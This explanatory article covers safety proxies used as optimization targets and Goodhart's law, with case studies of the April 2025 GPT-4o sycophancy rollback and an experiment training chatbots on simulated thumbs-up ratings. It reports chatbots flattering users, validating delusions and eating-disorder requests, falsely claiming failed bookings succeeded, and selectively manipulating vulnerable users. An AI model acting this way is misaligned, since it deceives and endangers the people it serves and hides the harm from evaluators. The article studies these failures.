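# Safety signals used as optimization targets in driving systems and chatbots

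## How a safety signal becomes a target, and why it can then mislead

A surrogate safety signal is a frequent, easily recorded event or rating that developers use to estimate a harm that is rare, delayed or hard to observe. Makers of driving systems count hard braking because they assume that a car that often stops abruptly is often getting into trouble. Makers of chatbots count thumbs-up clicks, assuming that people seldom give them to answers that let them down. The signal can serve as a measure while developers only monitor it. Once they use it to change the product, it becomes an optimization target, meaning a quantity that training, tuning or product decisions aim to raise or lower. The signal can then improve while the harm it was meant to estimate gets worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value as a measure once people or systems optimize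 it.

### Why developers need surrogates

Crashes that kill or seriously injure someone are too rare to guide the people who write driving software. Waymo, a driverless taxi company whose published record covers five US metropolitan areas, had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Over that distance, its cars had about 0.01 such crashes per million miles, against 0.21 for a benchmark of human drivers. They had 0.67 crashes per million miles with any reported injury, and 0.29 in which an airbag went off. In an earlier update, Waymo said its fleet drove over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, these rates would mean two or three injury crashes a week, about one airbag crash a week, and one serious crash roughly every six months.

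If a faulty update doubled the rate of serious crashes, the chance of a week with no such crash would drop from about 96% to about 92%, which nobody could detect from that week's record. Waymo also counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, so the record is even less informative about the software. Over years and hundreds of millions of miles, crash counts can establish that a fleet does better than human drivers, but they don't help distinguish last month's good updates from the bad ones.

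Psychological harm is even harder to count. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior among the concerns that an overly agreeable model raises. Gradual dependence on a chatbot produces no police report, and the developer may never learn of it.

Traffic engineers met the same difficulty decades before driverless cars. In the 1980s the US Federal Highway Administration published guidelines for judging a location by its traffic conflicts, which observers counted by hand. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) explains that conflicts were used because they happen far more often than crashes, and places with many conflicts are more prone to crashes. Later surrogate measures relied on sensors. One was time-to-collision, the number of seconds before two road users would collide if they stayed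 on their present courses. Most of these measures need cameras or other equipment at a fixed spot, but detecting hard braking requires only a connected car.

### What hard braking predicts

A hard braking event is a deceleration above a set threshold, and the car or phone records it whether or not the driver needed to brake. Arora and Li (2026), in *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk*, used a threshold of 3 meters per second squared, or about 0.3 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object. *Handheld Cellphone Use and Risky Driving in Adolescents* used 0.40 g, and a study of New Jersey highways used about 0.2 g. Because the thresholds differ, counts from these studies are not directly comparable. A developer could also cut its own count by raising the threshold, without changing how its cars drive.

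The most extensive recent evidence that hard braking tracks crashes comes from Li and colleagues at Google, Virginia Tech and other institutions. They compared braking data from cars running Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia, segment by segment along the roads. Hard braking was recorded on 18 times as many segments as crashes were. The team then fitted a negative binomial regression, a standard model for counts that vary more than simple chance would produce, adjusting for traffic volume, segment length and features such as road type, number of lanes and the presence of a ramp.

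In both states, segments with more hard braking per mile driven had more crashes per mile driven, and the association was statistically significant. It was much stronger in Virginia, where the coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If these are natural logarithms, a segment with twice the hard braking has about 17% more crashes in Virginia and between 1% and 2% more in California. Li and colleagues suggest that local traffic, roads and driving habits may explain the difference. Because the association varies this much, a developer who learns that hard braking has fallen by half cannot calculate from that how many crashes were avoided.

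The signal looks more useful for finding dangerous places. Arora and Li found about 70 times as much hard braking at a merge in the San Francisco Bay Area, where Highway 880 feeds into Highway 101, as on an average California freeway. The merge had averaged a crash every six weeks for a decade. Braking data can identify such a place without a decade of crash reports.

One weakness of the Google data is that the braking came from a single recent month and the crashes from many earlier years, so the comparison can pick up only the effects of things that stay fairly stable, such as the layout of a road. *Evaluating Harsh Braking Events as a Surrogate Measure of Crash Risk*, the New Jersey study, avoids this by matching more than 8.5 million vehicle records with about 45,000 crashes from the same six months of 2024. It found that each additional braking event on a one-mile stretch of interstate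 was associated with about 1% more expected crashes.

All of this evidence concerns places. Arora and Li state that their results support no conclusion about whether hard braking identifies dangerous drivers, and some evidence suggests that it does not. The University of Waterloo's *Speed identified as the best predictor of car crashes* reports that researchers there analyzed 28 million trips by insurance customers in Ontario and Texas. Speeding strongly predicted crashes, but the researchers could not establish a statistically significant link for hard braking. This does not prove that no link exists. Although the question is unsettled, *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training*, the protocol for a randomized trial with newly licensed teenagers, uses hard braking per 100 miles as its main measure of crash risk.

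Li and colleagues also cite an older test for such surrogates, which requires a strong correlation with crashes and a similar causal mechanism. A regression across road segments provides evidence about the correlation, but it doesn't show what would happen to crashes if someone set out to reduce the braking.

### From monitor to target

A thumbs-up is a user's one-click mark of approval on a single answer. There is less evidence that it indicates safety than there is for hard braking. OpenAI considers the signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined which new users of Meta's chatbot were still active in the second week. A share of thumbs-up that was 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 5% higher odds of staying. For heart reactions the figure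 was 8%, and a higher share of thumbs-down was associated with 7% lower odds. These are correlations with continued use, and people may well keep using a chatbot that is bad for them.

Engineers can make such a signal a target by rewarding it in training, tuning the system against it, or using it as a launch criterion. Han and colleagues used the heart reaction in all three ways.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by making high-scoring outputs or actions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. For a chatbot, the developer has the model answer prompts, scores the answers, and adjusts the model accordingly. The score is the reward signal, and developers usually combine several, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. Because live users cannot rate every practice answer, Han and colleagues trained a second model on a million past examples to predict the probability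 that a user would attach a heart to an answer. They used that prediction as a reward alongside those for helpfulness and safety.

Engineers can optimize a safety signal through tuning, without a learning algorithm aimed at it. They change a setting, check the signal, and keep the change if the signal improved. At Meta, the setting was the weight on hearts in the combined reward, and the team tried 0, 0.1 and 0.3. In a car, it might be the confidence threshold for detecting an obstacle before the software brakes. An engineer who raises that threshold until there are fewer hard stops has optimized the hard-stop count, just as a training run would.

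The launch decision often depends on an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. Users are assigned at random, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the version. Han and colleagues ran three versions of their chatbot on at least a million prompts each. Users put hearts on only about 0.1% of messages, so the baseline received roughly a thousand hearts. With that much data, a 28% rise was clearly statistically significant, but a 9.7% rise was barely so. OpenAI's tests compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among a small group of users. The company launched a GPT-4o update partly because of good results in such tests, then withdrew it days later.

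When developers use test results to decide which version to release, the signal selects among versions even if it was never used in training. Han and colleagues proposed blocking any release with a lower predicted rate of heart reactions, provided that separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety stayed in place. Across ten earlier versions, their predictions had correlated with live heart-reaction rates at 0.95. This high correlation shows only how well predicted hearts match real ones. If a developer trains on hearts and then uses them to decide what to launch, the launch check is not independent of the training signal.

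### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In a 1975 work on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the idea through Keith Hoskin's reformulation to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's now-familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

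That sentence covers several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart is the simplest form, and it is unavoidable with any imperfect measure. Picking the highest score also favors errors that raise the score, so the chatbot answer with the most approval out of a hundred ranks first partly because it is good and partly because of error in its score.

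Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes a measure beyond the range where anyone had checked that it tracks the goal. For example, ordinary drivers who make fewer hard stops may be better at anticipating hazards, but a car that almost never stops hard may be failing to detect what is in front of it.

In causal Goodhart, someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Meta's users tended to give hearts as a conversation closed, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The chatbot version with the heaviest weight on hearts used "bye" in 2.8% of its answers, up from 0.72%, sometimes when the user wasn't leaving. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar problem with length. If informative answers happen to be long, training on a score that favors length can produce longer answers that are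 no better.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own aims. For example, a driver whose insurance premium rises with every hard stop has a reason to drive through a light that has just turned red.

### Noise and flattery: two worked examples

The damage from optimizing a measure depends heavily on why the measure differs from the goal. Two invented cases about chatbot replies show this.

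In the noise case, a reply's approval equals its quality plus random noise. Quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The developer generates 100 replies and keeps the one with the highest approval.

The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Approval has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41, and the winning reply's approval averages 2.5 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Quality and noise contribute equally to the variance, so on average half of that 3.5 is quality and half is noise. The developer therefore gains about 1.8 standard deviations of quality, compared with 2.5 if it could measure quality directly.

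Approval overstates the winning reply's quality here, but that reply is still far better than a typical one, and more effort improves the result further. Choosing among 10,000 replies instead of 100 raises the gain in quality from 1.8 to about 2.7. Averaging four independent ratings of each of the original 100 raises it to 2.2. However, approval becomes a weaker measure of quality among the top replies. Its correlation with quality is 0.71 over all replies but only about 0.30 within the top 1% by approval, so it does little to identify the best of them.

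In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analyze the general case, where a measure equals the goal plus a discrepancy. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization of the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. A normally distributed discrepancy produces only a very weak version of the law. The problem begins when the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are not very rare. The top scores then come mostly from the largest errors. If that tail follows a power law and is thicker than the goal's tail, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

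*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) draws a similar distinction for chatbot training. If error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, harder optimization can raise quality without limit, but with heavy-tailed error it can end with replies no better than the untrained starting model's. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. That would be reassuring if errors were also independent of quality, but they think this assumption fails in practice.

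The flattery case does not assume independence. Let *f* be the amount of flattery in a reply. The reply's quality is 2 − *f*²/4, so the damage is slight at first but grows quickly as *f* increases. Users enjoy flattery for its own sake, so approval equals quality plus *f*, or 2 + *f* − *f*²/4. Approval rises while its slope, 1 − *f*/2, is positive, and peaks at *f* = 2.

| Flattery (*f*) | Approval | Quality |
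|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |

Maximizing approval raises it from 2 to 3 and cuts quality from 2 to 1. Most of the drop in quality comes between *f* = 1 and *f* = 2, where quality falls by 0.75 points and approval rises by only 0.25. Stopping early would limit the damage, but the approval figures don't show where to stop.

This is the dangerous kind of error because the usual remedies for a poor measure don't fix it. More ratings average out noise, but in the flattery case a million ratings would only confirm that approval is 3. An A/B test of the flattering version against the plain one would correctly show a 50% rise in approval, and a launch rule based on approval would allow the flattering version to be released. A study of past data wouldn't have revealed the problem either. If earlier replies contained little flattery and differed mainly in quality, approval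 would have tracked quality almost perfectly until someone began to train on it.

A count of hard braking has the same weakness. It rises when a car brakes for a false alarm or for a child in the road, but not when the car misses a hazard and fails to brake. A developer can therefore lower the count by removing false alarms or by creating missed hazards, and the count alone does not show which happened. The drivers in Li and colleagues' data braked as people ordinarily do, and no one was adjusting their braking to improve the count. The link between braking and crashes on those roads may not hold for a car whose software has been tuned to brake less.

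## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users so heavily that the company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. This fault is usually called sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating a user when the situation calls for correction or disagreement. OpenAI published two explanations within about a week, and newspapers later interviewed the staff involved. Both OpenAI and the reporters attribute the fault largely to training on user approval, though OpenAI was more tentative.

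### How OpenAI trained and reviewed updates

The update changed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024. For each update, OpenAI's engineers took a base model pre-trained to predict text and trained it to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then applied reinforcement learning, in which the rewards depended on whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked them, and whether they followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

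An update typically combined many small changes. Engineers tested each one separately, then merged them into one model and sent it for review. The separate tests could not show how the changes would interact.

The review had several parts, and a model that flattered well-meaning people could pass most of them. Offline evaluations tested the model on fixed sets of questions in areas such as math, coding and personality, without live users. Experienced staff also talked with the model at length, which the company informally called a "vibe check." Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do and with answers to high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (invented facts), but used the results mainly to track progress over time. The last step was an A/B test on a small share of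 users.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how the April candidates went through this process. Engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Four employees told the reporters that in the A/B test, users preferred the responses of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the rate at which people returned had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team.

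### From rollout to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI wrote in its release notes that the update improved how ChatGPT saved memories and solved scientific and technical problems, and that "subtle changes" made the model more proactive in guiding conversations. The notes included no known limitations and nothing about training on user feedback. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. By Saturday he had conceded that the model "glazes too much," slang for flattering lavishly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

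Users were already posting examples. One had asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects others. ChatGPT reassured a user who claimed to have saved a toaster from a runaway trolley at the cost of three cows and two cats. Another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and the model supplied them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, describes a user who told ChatGPT they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking the truth.

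Several of these users were deliberately provoking the model, and people tend to share the most striking replies, so the screenshots don't show how often ordinary users encountered this behavior. But OpenAI acknowledged that, besides complimenting users, the model had validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The company watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday, April 27, that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's first message. This change did not require retraining. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the old and new prompts and found that the company had replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" and tone with instructions to be warm and honest and to avoid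 sycophantic flattery.

Willison later reported that OpenAI had ruled out the "vibe" phrase in the old system prompt as the cause, and that other observers said the phrase had been there for much longer. The old wording had been suspected for a day or two, after Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. The new prompt was a stopgap. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out at the time that instructions alone cannot remove a habit of flattery that fine-tuning has built into a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

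On Monday, April 28, OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid introducing new faults. Free users had the earlier model back by Tuesday morning, and paying users got it back later that day.

### Which version came back

OpenAI described the restored model only as an earlier version with more balanced behavior. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, a version released in late March, and report that GG was sycophantic too. They write that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in math, science and coding. Altman himself had complained on Sunday that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates were too sycophantic, in a post that Live Science reproduces in *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*.

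*The User Is Always… a Genius!* instead identifies the restored version as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, from the previous November. OpenAI's release notes fit GG better. The company wrote that it had "reverted the most recent update," and the update before that one dates from March 27. Going back to the November version would also have undone the changes made in January and March.

Which model OpenAI restored affects the diagnosis. *M-CARE* (2026), which presents AI misbehavior as clinical case reports, claims that GPT-4o was not "pathologically sycophantic" before the update and that the update introduced the condition. The paper relies on OpenAI's public communications for this case. Altman's post and the Times report both suggest that the model was too agreeable before HH, though the paper's claim may still be true if "pathologically" refers only to severe sycophancy.

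Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was in general use for only about four days, so it is unlikely to have caused many of these crises, and the reporters do not attribute them to it.

### The new reward signal

OpenAI gave its first explanation on April 29 in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blaming too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. In its May 2 post, the company added that the update had introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this signal and the other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company did not explain what the primary signal measured or how much weight either signal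 carried.

Reinforcement learning trains a model to raise its combined score, so one reward signal can weaken the effect of another even if the other stays the same. If the primary signal penalizes flattery but the thumbs-up signal rewards it, how much the trained model flatters users depends on the weight given to each signal.

In the earlier flattery example, a reply with flattery *f* had a quality of 2 − *f*²/4, and approval equaled quality plus *f*. Suppose the developer rewarded only quality at first and now adds a bonus of 0.2*f*, because the new signal gives approval a little weight. The reward becomes 2 − *f*²/4 + 0.2*f*, which is highest at *f* = 0.4. Quality falls from 2 to 1.96 while approval rises from 2 to 2.36, so a developer who saw those results would probably keep the change.

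Now suppose the update includes two more changes, each adding another bonus of 0.2*f*. Each looks as good as the first when tested alone. Together, the three changes make the bonus 0.6*f*, which raises the best-scoring amount of flattery to 1.2 and lowers quality to 1.64. One change lowered quality by 0.04 points, but all three lower it by 0.36, because the loss grows with the square of the flattery. Approval still rises to 2.84, higher than with any single change.

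These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the pattern OpenAI described, in which changes that had each looked beneficial may have made the model sycophantic when combined. The candidate changes included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a more general result about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers use people's judgments of responses to build the reward. For a fixed reward, harder optimization increases sycophancy if sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the high-scoring replies that the model produces before this training. Developers could check for this in advance by sampling replies from the starting model, scoring them with the proposed reward, and counting how many of the top scorers are sycophantic.

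### How firmly the evidence supports this explanation

OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. It wrote that the changes "may have played a part," and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift because people sometimes favor agreeable responses. The company had seen stored memories make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which proposes what investigators should record after an AI system fails, cites the episode as a failure whose cause was not obvious even to the developer.

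Training the same update again without the thumbs signal would directly test how much of the sycophancy depended on that signal. Neither of OpenAI's posts includes this comparison.

Individual employees were more definite. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams who examined what went into HH found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Will Depue, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, also blamed training on short-term feedback, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*. Joanne Jang, then head of model behavior, wrote on Reddit that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback. These statements support one another, but they all come from inside the company, and no outsider has been able to repeat the analysis.

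It is also unclear how new the practice was. In the May post, OpenAI called the thumbs data an "additional reward signal" that the update introduced. Willison was surprised that the company had apparently collected the clicks for a couple of years without training on them. But in the April post, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as one of the ways it ordinarily taught its models. Both statements could be true if the company had previously used the clicks differently, for example to choose training examples, and first used them as a separate reward in this update.

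### Local user preference optimization

OpenAI had reportedly been training GPT-4o from the start on a kind of user approval other than thumbs ratings. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, describes a method that staff called "local user preference optimization," or LUPO. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT would show users two responses to the same question and ask which they preferred. OpenAI turned the answers into a training signal. Records of which of two or more responses a person chose are called preference data.

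A head-to-head choice has an advantage over a thumbs-up because both responses answer the same question for the same person, so an easy question or a cheerful user cannot make one look better than the other. But the user still chooses right away, and if people enjoy flattery, the flattering response can win as easily as it earns a thumbs-up.

People who worked on the model told Schechner and colleagues that prerelease versions that were trained heavily on user signals improved little on internal tests of abilities such as science and reasoning. The same approach did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. OpenAI had entered GPT-4o there anonymously. LM Arena's votes closely resemble the comparisons that OpenAI used internally to compute a "win rate," so the model was doing well on much the same kind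 of test it had trained for.

This gap shows that a model can gain a lot in voter preference with hardly any gain in measured ability, so OpenAI had reason to ask what else voters were rewarding. The gap does not prove that it was flattery. Voters may have liked clearer writing or a friendlier tone, which a science test would miss and many users would count as real improvements.

According to the same report, engineers kept relying on user signals in later updates because GPT-4o had been so successful, although some staff had warned earlier that overusing them could make the model unsafe. The report relies on unnamed sources and links the method to GPT-4o and its later updates, but doesn't establish how much it contributed to HH. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company balances user feedback with expert review, multiple safety systems and extensive testing. If the report is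 right, the thumbs signal in April supplemented training that was already based on approval, which would help explain why GG, the March version, was also sycophantic.

### The decision to launch

User approval influenced the April update again when OpenAI decided whether to release it. The offline evaluations, including those that tested behavior, generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that people liked the new model. Some expert testers, however, said that it "felt" slightly off. None of OpenAI's deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, so the company had no measure of it to compare with the A/B results. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

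OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold an update with good results because of subjective impressions alone. It released the update because test users had responded well, and later acknowledged that this was the wrong decision.

The Times reported a more specific warning. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy. OpenAI, however, wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be accurate if staff discussed the fault in the channel without recording it as a formal test finding. But they suggest different things about what the people approving the launch could have known.

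OpenAI's internal records may eventually settle this. In June 2026, 42 US states subpoenaed the company for records on matters including ChatGPT's sycophancy, as reported in eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*.

The A/B test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks used in training, so it was poorly suited to catching a problem that training on approval had created. Neither newspaper reports that OpenAI trained directly on daily return rates, so those may have been a more independent check, but people who enjoy flattery may also return more often. The launch team needed a held-out measure, one kept out of training and tuning so that the team could still use it to check the result.

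### Does Goodhart's law explain the failure?

*M-CARE* describes the episode as a case of Goodhart's law, and Georgetown Law calls it reward hacking, in which a system learns to exploit how its trainers score it. This explains the training stage well if OpenAI's diagnosis is correct. Thumbs-up clicks had been a useful sign of a good answer, but after OpenAI began to reward them, the resulting model did well with test users while becoming less honest with them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, this is closest to causal Goodhart, since flattery raises approval without improving the answer. The public evidence still lacks the figures needed to demonstrate this explanation, such as sycophancy scores and thumbs-up rates from before and after the change.

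Choosing among a handful of finished versions optimizes approval much more weakly than training does. If approval is normally distributed across candidates, the best of five will on average be only about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts the model over a very large number of scored responses. The A/B test therefore probably contributed more by failing to block the flattery than by creating it, although it may also have favored the most flattering candidate.

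The lack of a sycophancy test is a different kind of failure. OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the problem because they had never measured sycophancy well enough, not because they had lost their value through overuse. A model that had become sycophantic through some unrelated mistake would have passed them just as easily. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler stressed that the company had not run the right tests. Anthropic, a competitor, had already developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and Georgetown Law's brief lists public datasets for testing sycophancy.

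OpenAI had already decided that its models should not be sycophantic. Adler told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec had an entire section on the subject, and that he found it concerning that the company had deployed a model with such clearly different goals. OpenAI had no launch test of whether the model obeyed this rule. A test could have given the company a measurable reason to reject a flattering candidate, though it would not have prevented training from producing one.

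Georgetown Law's brief presents the lack of a sycophancy evaluation as part of a wider decline in safety work at OpenAI. The company dissolved one of its safety teams in May 2024 and, according to the Financial Times, cut the time and resources for safety testing shortly before the April update. This evidence is circumstantial, because the brief doesn't link either change to the missing evaluation.

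OpenAI could have decided against the launch on the same evidence. The people best placed to notice the fault had warned the company, which gave their warning less weight than the A/B results. How unreasonable that was depends partly on how often testers' earlier doubts had proved correct, which OpenAI has not reported. A company that stopped every update because a tester felt uneasy would release very little. If the Model Behavior team had already identified sycophancy by name, as the Times reports, the decision is harder to defend, because staff could have spent a few days measuring it before the release.

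### What OpenAI promised to change

Most of the reforms OpenAI announced concerned its launch process. The company would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as formal reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases on the basis of proxy measurements or qualitative judgments, even when A/B results looked good, and to explicitly approving a model's behavior before each launch. It was adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. For some releases, it planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try the model and give feedback before launch. It also promised to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

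OpenAI offered less detail about training. In its April post, it promised to refine its training methods and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy, and to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight in its use of feedback. Long-term satisfaction should be harder to win with empty praise than a thumbs-up on a single answer, but it is still a form of user approval, and people can remain satisfied with a chatbot that encourages their mistakes. The company later told Schechner and colleagues that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. It also planned to let users choose among several default personalities.

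Some of OpenAI's practices showed early signs of change. On June 6, 2025, the company announced that it was rolling back an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. The next day, it published an update to ChatGPT's voice mode along with the update's known limitations, including occasional drops in audio quality. But when Georgetown Law published its brief on July 30, OpenAI had released only high-level summaries of its sycophancy fixes and had not arranged for independent verification.

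## An experiment that trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up

About five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on user approval alone. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (LLMs are the large language models behind chatbots) describes how they took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and lying about failed bookings. The researchers knew exactly which signal they had added and could compare the model before and after, whereas OpenAI later had to work backward from a faulty product that combined many changes.

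### Training on binary feedback, step by step

A thumbs rating applies to a single reply, whereas the usual form of RLHF needs comparisons between two replies to the same prompt. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses, needs only a good-or-bad label for each reply. Williams and colleagues ran it in a loop:

1. The chatbot responded to a fresh batch of opening situations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had written about 128,000 of these in advance, and no situation appeared twice in a run.
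2. Another model played the user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. In three of the four settings this was a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and in the fourth it was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.
3. The researchers labeled the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. Out of 160 conversations, that leaves ten of each.
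4. KTO adjusted the model to make the thumbs-up replies more probable and the thumbs-down replies less probable.
5. The updated model went back to step 1, and the loop ran until the average rating stopped rising.

In step 4, KTO compares the model with a reference copy. For each reply it computes *r*, the logarithm of the reply's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the reference copy, so a reply that has become twice as likely has an *r* of 0.69. Training raises σ(β(*r* − *z*)) for a thumbs-up reply and σ(β(*z* − *r*)) for a thumbs-down reply. Here *z* estimates how far the model as a whole has drifted from the reference, β is a constant (0.1 in this experiment), and σ is an S-shaped function that flattens near 0 and 1. Because σ flattens, a reply whose probability has already moved far in the right direction has little further effect on training.

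This calculation doesn't depend on whether a reply was true or safe. The researchers didn't supply harmful replies for the model to imitate, so the model had to produce a slightly worse reply by chance, and the simulated user had to like it. Williams and colleagues were surprised that this was enough to overcome the model's safety training so quickly.

### What the model learned in each setting

At first, every simulated user was willing to reward harmful replies. Before training, the model behaved almost entirely properly, except that it gave some bad advice in one setting and strongly tended to agree with users about politics. After training, harmful behavior had increased sharply in all four settings.

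In therapy talk, users described a problem such as gambling, drinking or theft and rewarded the chatbot for supporting what they wanted to do. One invented user, a pharmacist, planned to take medication from work and sell it to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called this "a temporary loan" and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice.

In the booking assistance task, the chatbot had a tool for reserving flights, hotels, restaurants or event tickets, and the tool always failed. Users could not see the error and tended to give low ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of booking, or to carry on as if it had never tried. These tactics did not require gullible users, since anyone who cannot see the error can be fooled for a while.

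Users asking for action advice were deciding whether to do something risky for the first time. If they went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the dangers. It told a simulated transplant patient that missing one dose of anti-rejection medication probably wouldn't make "a huge difference," and the patient stopped taking it.

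Political questions came from liberal, conservative, socialist and alt-right users. Training made an existing fault worse here, until the model endorsed even the most extreme views. When one user suggested that political change sometimes requires violence, the model agreed and cited Stalin as an example.

The team also found the same pattern in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, compared with Llama's 8 billion. A simpler training method that used only the best-rated conversations gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

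### When only 2% of users reward harm

Many people in therapy would rate a reply that told them a difficult truth above one that encouraged them to relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy-talk experiment with two groups of users. "Gameable" users rewarded the chatbot for validating harmful plans, while the others rewarded compassionate replies that set boundaries. The chatbot also received notes, presented as its memory of the user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on its advice and the others as independent.

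Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model gave harmful replies to them, while treating the other 98% much as it had before training. The researchers illustrated this with two nearly identical profiles of Mateo, a restaurant owner who had been shouting at his staff and his wife. One described him as receptive to feedback about his anger, and the model praised him for acknowledging the harm and offered to explore its causes. The other described him as believing the chatbot's advice was infallible, and the model told him that his staff and family were weak and his wife should be more submissive.

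In its blog post of the same name, the team reports that gameable users received almost the same amount of harmful behavior whatever their share of the population. The team suggests that the number of examples matters more than the percentage. A model can learn to talk about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris, and 2% of a million rated conversations is 20,000 conversations. The other users' ratings don't stop the model from learning the harmful behavior, because it can satisfy both groups by answering them differently.

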